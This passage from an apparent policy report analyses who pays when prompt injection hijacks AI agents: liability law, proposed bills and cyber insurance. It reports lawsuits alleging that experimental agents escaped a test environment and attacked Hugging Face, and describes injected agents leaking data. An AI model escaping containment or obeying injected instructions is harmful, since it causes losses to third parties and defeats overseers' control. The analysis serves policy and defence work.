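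To recover the loss from the loan, a patient who gets into court still has to trace the loan to this leak, even though the same details may already have leaked from other companies. Courts usually award nothing for distress in a negligence case unless the patient was also physically injured. California makes it easier to sue the clinic, because patients there can each claim $1,000 from a health provider that negligently releases their medical records, without proving financial loss. That law usually won't cover the developer of a general-purpose model.

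### Whether a model is a product

Under strict product liability, the patient would not, in principle, have to prove carelessness. But American courts have traditionally applied it to physical goods and treated much software as a service or as information.

Hilbert reports that most courts now look at individual features of digital products, while at least one has treated an entire AI chatbot as a product, in the 2025 decision *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A 14-year-old had used that chatbot before his suicide. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who also died by suicide, are suing OpenAI for strict liability and negligence in designing ChatGPT.

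A court could decide that a model is a product and still dismiss the patient's claim. In many states, she would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, which is much like proving negligence. Product liability also generally excludes purely financial losses. Treating models as products would matter more if a prompt injection made an agent unlock a door or change a machine's settings and somebody got hurt.

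### The same claim in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and settles several of these points. IAPP's *Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2024), a chart from an association of privacy professionals, lists AI systems and software sold as a service as covered products. Under the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), the new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Models already on sale by then generally stay under the old rules unless the developer substantially modifies them.

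Any natural person who suffers damage can sue, including someone who never bought the product, so the patient qualifies and the clinic doesn't. An insurer that has compensated her could take over her claim, and consumer groups can sue on behalf of many victims. She can sue the manufacturers of both the finished product and a defective component, which could include the model. A contract can't limit this liability, so the developer's caps wouldn't protect it.

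A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider relevant safety requirements, including cybersecurity requirements, many of which will come from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. If the manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.

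Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability also isn't reduced because a third party contributed to the damage. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. A developer that sold a defective model therefore couldn't reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the attacker who wrote the email.

Two provisions have opposite effects on a developer's liability for a model it keeps updating. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a rival's lower attack success rate wouldn't by itself prove a defect. But a manufacturer that controls a product's software after the sale can be liable for failing to provide updates needed for safety. A developer that knew how to protect an old model and didn't do so would therefore have a weaker defence.

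### Copied data do not count as damage

The patient's claim fails because the theft of her file does not meet the directive's definition of damage. According to the European Parliament's summary, the directive covers "destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes". The thief copied the file, and the clinic still has the original. Even destroying the file would not count, because the clinic uses it professionally.

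The European Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, referred to "loss or corruption" of data. Under that wording, a lawyer might have argued that losing control of data counts as losing it. The final text replaces "loss" with "destruction", which makes that argument much harder, and the final recitals rule it out. They distinguish destroyed data from leaked data and list privacy infringements and pure economic loss among the harms that don't create liability by themselves.

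The directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, so the patient could still claim if the exposure of her records caused, for example, diagnosed depression, but not if it caused only ordinary distress.

The same weakness in a model can therefore lead to very different results, depending on what the attacker makes the agent do.

| What the injected agent does | US negligence or product liability | EU directive |
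| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies a patient's file to a stranger | Depends on the state; the economic loss rule may bar it | No, unless it causes a recognised psychological injury |
| Deletes someone's family photographs | Unsettled; courts disagree on whether data are property | Yes |
| Sends money from a personal account | Often a purely financial loss | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Deletes a company's customer database | Mostly a matter of contract | No; companies can't sue |
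| Unlocks a door for an attacker who injures someone | Yes, if the claimant proves a defect or carelessness | Yes, if the product was defective |

Exfiltration is the harm that security researchers discuss most, and the directive mostly leaves it to the GDPR, and so to the clinic.

A separate AI Liability Directive might have helped. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault, which can cover losses that product liability leaves out. It would have let courts order providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a proven fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The patient would still have had to prove fault, and her country's law would still have decided which losses counted. In February 2025, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October.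 Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, had opposed the withdrawal.

### The argument over software liability

For decades, sellers of ordinary software have used contract terms and the economic loss rule to avoid most liability for insecure products. In its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* of March 2023, the Biden administration proposed that Congress stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, set a higher standard of care for software used in high-risk situations, and create a safe harbour for companies that develop software securely.

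The White House's cyber office held a legal symposium on software liability in 2024, but the Biden administration left office without getting a liability law through Congress. The Trump administration has favoured lighter regulation. In June 2025 it cancelled plans to make software suppliers give the government evidence of their secure development practices.

Meanwhile, courts have had to apply existing law. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines claimed losses of about $500 million. CrowdStrike said its contract limited any liability to a few million dollars. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta continue with claims for gross negligence and computer trespass, which might let it recover more. Unlike a large airline, the patient with a $3,000 loss can't afford to litigate for years over whether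 such a limit applies, unless she joins a class action.

In 2024, the legal scholar Jim Dempsey proposed a way to simplify such cases. He would set a minimum standard by listing well-known flaws that no product should contain, such as default passwords. A seller would be liable for harm caused by any listed flaw in its product. For harder flaws, a seller would avoid liability if it could show that it had followed recognised development practices.

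An agent's software would fit this scheme well. If an agent loads images from any address, or sends email to new recipients without asking, a court can recognise the flaw without much expert help. The model is harder to fit in, because no list of bad features separates a resistant model from a weak one. The law could set a maximum attack success rate, but whether a model met it would depend heavily on the test. With a limit of 3%, Claude Opus 5 would have qualified for the safe harbour on Anthropic's July 2026 figure of 2.0% and lost it on September's 4.8%, although the model was the same.

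Opponents of software liability argue that sellers would raise prices and lawyers would take much of the money. Supporters reply that customers and third parties already bear the cost of insecure software, and that a safe harbour would reduce legal expenses because sellers would know in advance what they had to do. This reply is weaker for prompt injection because nobody can yet specify what a careful developer does.

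Small companies would find compliance harder. If proving compliance costs $100,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company with $1 million in sales and 0.01% for one with $1 billion. Legislators can scale the duties to a company's size or apply them only to widely used products. This may be less of a problem for prompt injection, because a few large companies train most of the models that deployers use. The burden would be greater for the start-ups that build agents on those models.

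Volunteers who write open-source software earn nothing from it and can't control how others use it. Most proposals therefore exempt them and place liability on the company that puts their code into a commercial product. The EU directive takes this approach, exempting open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A large company that gives away an open-weight model to attract customers to its other services is a harder case, because its reasons are commercial.

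The evidence on how liability affects innovation is mixed. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after US states limited doctors' and hospitals' liability, perhaps because demand fell for devices that prevent mistakes. In a later study, they found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply after suppliers of implant materials suddenly faced much more liability, even though the implant makers did not. The suppliers earned little from implants and could stop selling to that market. An AI developer is unlikely to give up agents so easily, but it might stop selling to hospitals or small deployers, which would hurt the companies that build on its models.

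### Would the developer pay?

Current AI liability proposals differ widely, but they can be compared by whether each would make a developer pay for a successful prompt injection.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Would the developer pay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Only if existing law already made it liable |
| Ohio's cybersecurity safe harbour | In force since 2018 | No; it protects the business holding the data |
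| AI LEAD Act, US Senate | Introduced September 2025 | Yes, if a safer design was reasonable |
| RISE Act, US Senate | Introduced June 2025 | Probably not, if a professional was using the model |
| Rhode Island's S 358 | Introduced 2025 | Possibly, even without carelessness |
| White House plan for federal pre-emption | Recommended to Congress in March 2026 | States could not penalise it for a third party's crime |

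Of the federal proposals, the AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would help the patient most. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so the economic loss rule would no longer block her claim. It would also bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract. She would still have to prove that a safer design was available and would have prevented the leak, so she would again face the problem of showing that the design would have at least halved the attack's success rate.

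Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give developers immunity when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how each model works and how it fails. The bill might improve disclosure, but it could eliminate the patient's claim because a clinic was using the model. A court would first have to decide whether a leak counts as an error under the bill, which seems aimed mainly at bad advice. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in January 2027.

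Rhode Island's bill, which did not become law in 2025, would make developers of advanced models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who weren't using the system. It would apply where the user neither intended nor expected the harm and where a human who did the same thing would have committed a civil wrong. That describes the patient's case fairly well. She wasn't the user, the clinic didn't intend the leak, and a receptionist who sent her file to a stranger because of an odd email would have been careless. But the bill is mainly about AI systems that cause harm nobody intended, and an attacker intended this leak.

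Safe harbours usually protect the deployer. In Ohio, a business that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework has a defence against negligence claims after a data breach. If a clinic qualified, a patient whose data leaked would have more reason to pursue the AI developer, but the Ohio law would not make that claim easier. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have given developers a similar defence if a private body licensed by the state had certified their models. That defence applied to personal injury and property damage, so it would have changed little for leaked data.

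Congress can override state rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump ordered the Justice Department that December to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override many of them. Part of that recommendation would stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The drafters were probably thinking of people who use chatbots to plan crimes, but a prompt injection is also a third party's unlawful conduct, so broad wording could protect developers from paying for a weakness in their own models. If the wording covered only fines under AI-specific laws, the patient could still bring a negligence claim.

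### Compensation funds

A compensation fund could pay victims without proof of which company was at fault. In 2017, members of the European Parliament suggested one for robots, to cover damage that no insurance policy would pay for. Hilbert cites vaccine rules as one precedent for reforming AI liability. Under the US vaccine programme, created in 1986, manufacturers finance a fund through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. People with certain injuries can claim from the fund without proving that the vaccine was defective, and they must file a claim there before suing the manufacturer.

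A patient whose data leaked through an AI model would do much better with a fund for prompt injection losses than with a lawsuit. To collect from the fund, she would have to show that an injection caused the leak, but not, as in a lawsuit, that a better model would have stopped it.

The effect on developers depends on how the fund raises its money. Suppose each developer contributes in proportion to its sales. If a developer with 25% of the market spends $3 million on training that prevents $10 million of claims, its contribution falls by only $2.5 million, so it loses money. Its incentive to improve is still stronger than under a typical contract cap, but a developer with 1% of the market would have almost none.

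Contributions that rise with a model's attack success rate would give every developer a reason to improve, but they would need a test that developers couldn't train for. The vaccine tax doesn't vary with safety, which can work because a regulator decides which vaccines companies may sell. No regulator does this for AI models in the United States. Under another design, used in the American nuclear industry, the operators of all the other reactors contribute if an accident costs more than one plant's insurance covers. Each operator therefore has a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. AI developers whose models are vulnerable to the same attacks might have a similar interest in sharing what they learn.

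### Lawsuits over agents that nobody hijacked

Courts are now considering several lawsuits over whether developers are liable for what their agents do, but in these cases the agents caused harm without an attacker. In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California.

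Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's computer-crime law by switching off safeguards and giving the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. It also accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices that pass the harm from its decisions on to others. LASST's own loss is the time and money it had to divert to the incident. It seeks an order forbidding such conduct, not damages, so even a complete victory would not compensate anyone. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

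LASST relies on AB 316, the California law in the table. Under that law, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Two more cases followed in November. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over agents acting without human control, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). California then sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI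 replied that it was working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

OpenAI has no deployer or outside attacker to blame for its models' attack on Hugging Face, because it trained the models, chose their tasks, ran them and built the environment that failed to contain them. In a successful prompt injection, an outsider writes the instruction and a deployer has usually decided what the agent can reach, so the dispute is about how much the model's weakness contributed. AB 316 still lets a developer blame those other parties, since it leaves arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault available. The computer-crime claim would also be harder to bring against the developer. It requires someone to have knowingly accessed a system without permission,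 and in an injection that person is normally the attacker.

If a court accepts that OpenAI should have expected the attack because it knew how its models behaved, the patient could similarly argue that injections are foreseeable to a developer that measures how often they succeed. That would strengthen her claim, but it would also give developers another reason to publish less about their tests. Publishing has some legal value to developers too, because a published figure helps show that they warned deployers.

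In early comments on liability, US Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea that agents "break loose" and suggested that the developers or users who instruct them would be liable, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. In a prompt injection, neither the developer nor the user gives the harmful instruction. Ferguson also asked whether an innocent user should be liable for an unforeseen result, which is closer to the clinic's situation.

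### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its initial public offering that customers and users could bring claims over rogue agents, Reuters reported in September (*Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company*, 2026). Anthropic filed the public version, its *S-1*, on 26 October. Almazora's *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (2026) lists product liability, negligence and failure to warn among the possible claims.

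Anthropic warned investors that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over autonomous agents. In its view, it is also unsettled whether the law will treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else, and when those actions can legally bind the organisation that deployed the agent. The warning also covers security flaws, which would include prompt injection.

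If Anthropic believes this, it has more reason to spend on resistance than its contracts alone give it. In the earlier example, a cap that holds limits Anthropic's share of a $5 million loss to 4%. If there were a one-in-five chance that a court would set the cap aside and make Anthropic pay in full, its expected share would be about 23%, assuming it was otherwise liable.

However, the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic expects. A company preparing to sell shares can face lawsuits for leaving a serious risk out of its prospectus, but rarely for listing too many. Anthropic's list of risks ran to 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

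## What cyber insurance rewards and excludes

Cyber insurance pays some of the costs of an attack on a company's computer systems, such as investigating the breach, notifying the people affected and defending lawsuits. Insurers lose money when a prompt injection succeeds against a company they cover, so they have a reason to push deployers towards safer agents and more resistant models. This gives developers an incentive to improve their models only if insurers can tell which models are more resistant and charge deployers less for using them.

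### How an insurer can change security

Insurers usually start with a questionnaire about the customer's security, and customers often answer it incorrectly. In 2022, Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an American electronics company. The company had said it used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity in addition to a password. After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the company hadn't used it to protect its servers, and the company agreed to give up the policy.

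Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, suggest what insurers should ask about AI agents. Their questions include whether the agent carries out decisions or only recommends them, and whether the staff who manage its risks can explain good practices such as the "rule of two". Under that rule, an agent may do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, read private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. This is close to avoiding Willison's lethal trifecta, and an insurer could also check fairly easily whether the agent itself follows the rule. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells AI insurance and so gains if people accept the argument.)

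Cyber insurers can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular security control, and they now commonly require multi-factor authentication. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have spread its use much earlier and lessened the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021, but an insurer that sets strict requirements while its rivals compete for customers loses business.

Cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections. Trout and colleagues want insurers to reward designs such as CaMeL for their stronger guarantees. At the prices used earlier, CaMeL adds about $1.07 per task, or $10,700 a year for an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a year. A 25% discount on a $40,000 premium would save $10,000, almost all of the added cost.

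Exclusions leave the loss with the customer. If a policy didn't pay for transfers that an agent made without human approval, deployers would have a strong reason to require approval.

Insurers also learn from claims. After malpractice premiums for American anaesthetists rose in the 1970s, insurers let the profession's national society study their confidential claims files and develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, although better equipment also helped. Insurers could similarly use prompt injection claims to learn which permissions and models are repeatedly involved in thefts. Investigation would be harder, though, because Trout and colleagues point out that the web page that hijacked an agent may have changed or disappeared by the time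 anyone looks.

### How premiums could reward a resistant model

Suppose a deployer expects to lose $40,000 a year to injections with model A and $10,000 with model B. If an insurer pays out 60% of its premiums in claims, it has to charge about $66,700 a year to insure a user of model A and $16,700 to insure a user of model B. Choosing B saves the deployer $50,000 a year in premiums, so B's developer could charge up to that much more for an otherwise identical model. With 1,000 such customers, the developer could bring in up to $50 million more a year.

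The saving in premiums is larger than the $30,000 saving in losses because the example assumes the insurer's expenses and profit rise in proportion to claims. Some expenses, such as processing an application, are the same for every customer, so the actual premium saving would be smaller.

If the insurer can't tell the models apart and sells equally to users of each, the average expected loss is $25,000, so it charges everyone about $41,700. A deployer that switches from A to B then pays the same premium despite B's advantage.

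Some users of B may also decide that $41,700 is too much to insure an expected loss of $10,000. As they leave, the insurer's average loss and premium rise until it mostly insures users of A at close to $66,700. This is called adverse selection. It works like Akerlof's market for used cars, except that here the insurer is the one who can't judge quality.

The example assumes the policy pays for everything, but Trout and colleagues report that insurance covers only 28% of an insured company's losses in the average breach. At that rate, the deployer would still bear $28,800 a year in losses with model A and $7,200 with model B. It would have a reason to choose B even if the premiums were identical, provided it knew B was more resistant.

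An insurer that recognises B's advantage may still pass on only part of it. If the insurer's largest discount is 25% off the $41,700 premium, B's users save about $10,400, or roughly a fifth of the $50,000 they would save under accurate pricing.

Insurers need either a history of losses or a good test to price policies accurately. Loss histories go out of date quickly because developers release new models every few months, and a deployer can switch models halfway through a one-year policy. Published attack success rates rarely allow a fair comparison. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to test each customer's agent regularly, or pay someone else to do it. They would multiply the likely cost of a failure by its probability and by how much the customer uses the agent, then adjust for the system's design and the industry. Developers could supply the usage figures, since they already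 record every request.

Such tests would reward a deployer for any improvement to its agent, including switching to a model that better resists prompt injection. But restricting the agent's permissions is often quicker than changing models, and it earns the model's developer nothing.

### The developer's own policy

An insurer could also influence a developer directly by charging it less for liability insurance if its model resists injection well. This incentive depends on how much liability the developer has to insure. Standard contracts cap what a developer owes a customer at about a year's fees, and data owners have trouble suing the developer.

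Suppose a developer expects to pay $1 million a year in injection claims. If insurers pay out 60% of premiums in claims, its insurance would cost about $1.7 million a year, and a 25% discount would save it about $420,000. That is less than the $500,000 cost of one member of the ten-person team in the earlier example. If courts or legislators made the developer liable for $100 million a year, the same discount would save it about $42 million.

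The largest developers may not be able to buy enough insurance for this to matter. In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself. A developer that pays its own claims keeps all the money it saves by preventing them, but no outside insurer inspects its work.

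Trout and colleagues propose a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, for the leading AI developers. Their model is the American nuclear industry, where plant operators insure one another, inspect one another's plants and give discounts for good results. An AI mutual would have only a few members, all competitors, but each would have a financial reason to object if another neglected security. However, the proposal is mainly about catastrophes, and most losses from prompt injection would probably be too small for such a mutual to cover.

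### What insurers say they cover

Many insurance policies don't mention AI. When a policy neither names nor excludes a risk, its cover for that risk is called silent, as opposed to affirmative cover, which names the risk. With silent cover, the insurer and the policyholder may find out what is covered only after a loss. Trout and colleagues estimate that silent cover accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026.

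In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats, including prompt injection, against 26 insurance products: 14 AI policies and add-ons, six older types of insurance, and six sets of actual or expected exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, they recorded whether the product affirmatively covered the threat, was silent or unclear about it, excluded it, or had no public position. Three people coded every combination separately, using language models to help find sources. When they still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more cautious code.

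They found affirmative cover in 243 combinations, exclusions in 91, and silent or unclear products in 127. The other 969 had no public position. Armilla, Munich Re, AIUC and Testudo affirmatively covered both direct and indirect injection.

No product expressly covered or excluded the lethal trifecta, the combination of powers that lets a prompt injection attack steal data. Insurers therefore advertise cover for the attack without taking a public position on this combination. Leung and colleagues think insurers should consider it when deciding whom to insure and on what conditions. Some insurers may already do so privately.

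The study measures what insurers say publicly, not what their contracts cover or what they have paid. The researchers counted a threat as affirmatively covered if a product page named it, even though the contract might contain exceptions, so they call their count an upper bound. None of the insurers publishes detailed loss data for its AI products, so outsiders can't tell how often, if ever, they have paid a claim for prompt injection.

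The coverage insurers advertise also bears little relation to the incidents that occur. In a companion study, Leung and colleagues compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but they found no incidents of it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

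They expect most injection losses to remain cyber claims, with AI policies filling gaps. But many cyber policies require "unauthorised access" to a computer system. An insurer could argue that an injection doesn't meet this requirement, because the attacker may have sent only an ordinary email and the agent that opened the files had permission to do so.

American courts have split over a similar question in cases where criminals tricked employees by email. In 2016, an appeals court ruled that the oil company Apache's computer-fraud policy didn't cover payments it had sent to criminals, because the fraudulent email was only incidental to the transfers. In 2018, another appeals court ruled that an insurer had to cover Medidata, a software company whose staff had wired $4.8 million after receiving emails that appeared to come from its president.

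### Exclusions and new policies

Insurers have good reason to want clearer wording. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies not written with such an attack in mind. It argued with its insurers until they settled in January 2024. Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell specialist cover, responded to such cases by telling its members to state clearly whether their policies covered cyber losses.

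Insurers are now making similar changes for AI, some by excluding it and others by naming it in their coverage. The table shows the main examples from the study.

| Product or form | Available since | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Munich Re's aiSure | 2018 | Backs a seller's guarantee that its model will perform as promised |
| Armilla's liability policy | April 2025 | Covers AI errors and agent failures, up to $25 million |
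| AIUC's liability policy | July 2025 | Covers harm by agents, up to $50 million; tied to an audit |
| Testudo's liability policy | January 2026 | Covers AI liability for mid-sized companies |
| Verisk's exclusions | January 2026 | Let insurers remove generative AI from general liability policies |
| W. R. Berkley's exclusion | Filed late 2025 | Removes AI from policies for directors, professionals and fiduciaries |

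Verisk writes standard policy forms that many American insurers use. Its AI exclusions are optional and apply to general liability insurance, which mainly covers injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation. The exclusions change little for stolen data, because insurers have generally excluded data breaches from these policies for years. They matter more if a prompt injection makes an agent unlock a door and someone gets hurt.

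Berkley's exclusion is much broader than Verisk's. Leung and colleagues counted 39 of the 55 threats as excluded under Berkley's and three under Verisk's, though they think a court could read Verisk's wording more widely than they did. Trout and colleagues report that state regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed.

Several insurers have recently taken the opposite approach. In September 2026, Beazley confirmed that its cyber policies apply when AI contributes to an attack (Beinsure, *Beazley confirms AI-affirmative cyber insurance coverage*, 2026). In November, Cowbell announced a separate policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). The policy covers losses that ordinary cyber and general liability policies leave out (Rosanes, *Cowbell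 launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, 2026).

Coalition thinks existing policies should cover AI risks. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) describes additions that the company announced on 2 December to its cyber and technology cover. One applies when a technology company's AI output harms a customer because of "a hallucination or other error". A hijacked agent's output might count as an "other error", but a policyholder would want the policy to name prompt injection. Another addition covers the charges when criminals take over a company's AI account and use it.

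Affirmative cover lets deployers use agents with less fear of a ruinous loss. It doesn't by itself reward a model that resists prompt injection, because the insurer may charge deployers the same premium whichever model they use. Coverage limits are also low. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest companies will need 10 to 100 times the $50 million now available.

### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC publishes AIUC-1, a security and reliability standard for AI agents, and ties its insurance to an audit against that standard. The standard requires a programme of adversarial testing that includes prompt injection, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

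According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, certification starts with AIUC helping a company fix gaps in its policies and technology. AIUC then attacks the company's agent in production to test for risks such as prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls, and an auditor reviews the evidence. AIUC revises the standard and reruns the tests every quarter. The other three AI standards that Trout and colleagues compare set no pass mark for test results.

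Testing the whole agent makes sense for an insurer because claims result from what the whole agent does. But an agent built on a weak model can pass if the deployer restricts it enough. AIUC-1 has no controls for model developers, so it affects them only when customers find that one model makes certification easier than another.

A pass mark also rewards improvement only until the deployer meets it. If the limit were a 2% attack success rate, a deployer would benefit from switching to a model that cut its agent's rate from 3% to 1.9%. A model that cut the rate to 0.2% would bring no further insurance benefit unless the insurer also charged less for lower rates.

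AIUC has an interest in certifying customers because it sells them insurance. It also has a reason to be strict, because claims from AI agents it certified would hurt its business. This second incentive may be weaker than it seems because AIUC is a managing general agent, which designs and sells policies while other insurers normally pay most of the claims. However, AIUC would still lose those insurers' support after a run of bad losses.

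A certificate is useful to a buyer only if it identifies the agent, model version and data connections the auditor examined. If the vendor later changes the model, the results may no longer apply.

### When one flaw affects many policyholders

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because premiums from customers without claims can then cover the losses of those with claims. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million prompt injection claim. It expects 10 claims a year, totaling $10 million. If the claims are independent, it will have more than 20 in a year less than once every 500 years, so the annual total is fairly predictable.

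Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same model, and that each year there is a 1% chance that criminals find an attack that works on all of them. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but it comes as a $1 billion loss once a century on average. Because that could happen in any year, the insurer must always have access to $1 billion. If investors want an extra 10% a year for putting that money at risk, this costs the insurer $100 million a year. That is $100,000 per policy, to insure an expected loss of $10,000 per policy.

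The example is extreme, but agents do depend on a few suppliers. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have more than 80% of the business market for access to models. Researchers have also demonstrated attacks in which an injection spreads because one hijacked agent passes the malicious text to others, although nobody has yet caused a major loss this way.

Some features of the market reduce the danger. Developers can often patch a flaw quickly, each sells several models with different weaknesses, and many applications can switch to another company's model. But switching helps more with an outage than with a theft, since it can't bring back data that has already leaked. The same injection also often works on several companies' models, so the risks to different developers' customers aren't fully independent.

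Leung and colleagues found no product that covers this combined risk across many policyholders. They see the risk as the one truly new insurance problem in their study. They compare six solutions, from customers using more than one model supplier to a government guarantee, and expect the private arrangements to come first. Investors could also take some of the risk by buying catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a defined disaster happens. Nobody has agreed on what event would trigger such a bond for AI.

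Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model for now. This protects insurers, but it could remove the discount for using a model that resists prompt injection, because an insurer that doesn't cover model failures has little reason to care which model a customer uses. The deployer still has a reason to care, because it bears those losses itself.

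Such an exclusion would also be hard to apply to injection. In EchoLeak, the model followed the attacker's instructions, but several of Microsoft's filters failed too. An insurer would call that a model failure, the customer would call it a product failure, and only detailed logs could help settle the dispute.

Shared exposure could also give insurers a reason to fund safety work. In Tsoy's example, ten deployers would all gain from extra safety training, but none would gain enough to cover the developer's shortfall alone. An insurer that covers all ten could save more in claims than the shortfall, so it might pay for the training or for tests that put pressure on the developer. American insurers have supported such testing before. They helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash ratings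 have led carmakers to redesign their vehicles. An independent body that rated models' resistance to injection would help uninsured deployers too, but a single insurer might not fund it because its rivals would benefit without paying.

### Has cyber insurance improved security?

There is some evidence that cyber insurance helps reduce losses. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which insured companies' cyber losses grew by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy grew by 250%. They also compare the share of premiums that American cyber insurers pay out in claims. The gap between the best and worst quarters of the market widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They argue that accurate pricing alone can't explain such differences, and that the better insurers also made their customers safer.

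Neither comparison shows that insurance caused the improvement. Careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance, and insurers may turn away careless ones. An insurer that selects safer customers will pay fewer claims even if none of them improves its security.

Researchers who have studied insurers' practices have mostly been less impressed. In 2019, Sasha Romanosky (also one of Trout's co-authors) and three colleagues studied cyber policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers adjusted their prices for a customer's security practices, but others charged a flat rate or looked mainly at the customer's size and industry. If insurers struggled to price ordinary security, they will probably find it harder to price a model's resistance to prompt injection.

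In 2021, the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded from interviews and workshops that cyber insurance had done less to improve security than policymakers had hoped. Insurers lacked good data, and competition had discouraged them from asking much of their customers. Insurers tightened their standards after the ransomware losses, so they may do more today than these findings suggest.

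Insurance can also make security worse. Criminals may demand more from a victim they know is insured, and a company with good cover may take less care. Insurers' handling of claims can hide useful evidence too. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that the lawyers who manage breaches, whom insurers often choose, sometimes tell investigators not to write a report in case it helps someone sue. Without a report on a prompt injection, the developer may never learn which attack worked on its model.

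### Compulsory insurance

Few of these incentives reach companies that don't buy insurance, so some proposals would make it compulsory. In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems and a duty to insure against it. The Commission left compulsory insurance out of the AI Liability Directive it proposed two years later. *Delegation Rights* makes a suggestion similar to Parliament's, but for high-risk agents.

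The strongest argument for compulsory insurance is that it protects victims of companies that couldn't otherwise pay. It also limits adverse selection. In the earlier example, users of model B couldn't drop their insurance when the premium reached $41,700, so the pool wouldn't shrink to users of model A. But both groups would still pay the same premium. Compulsory insurance therefore rewards the choice of a resistant model only if insurers can measure resistance. If they can't, it forces careful deployers to subsidise careless ones.

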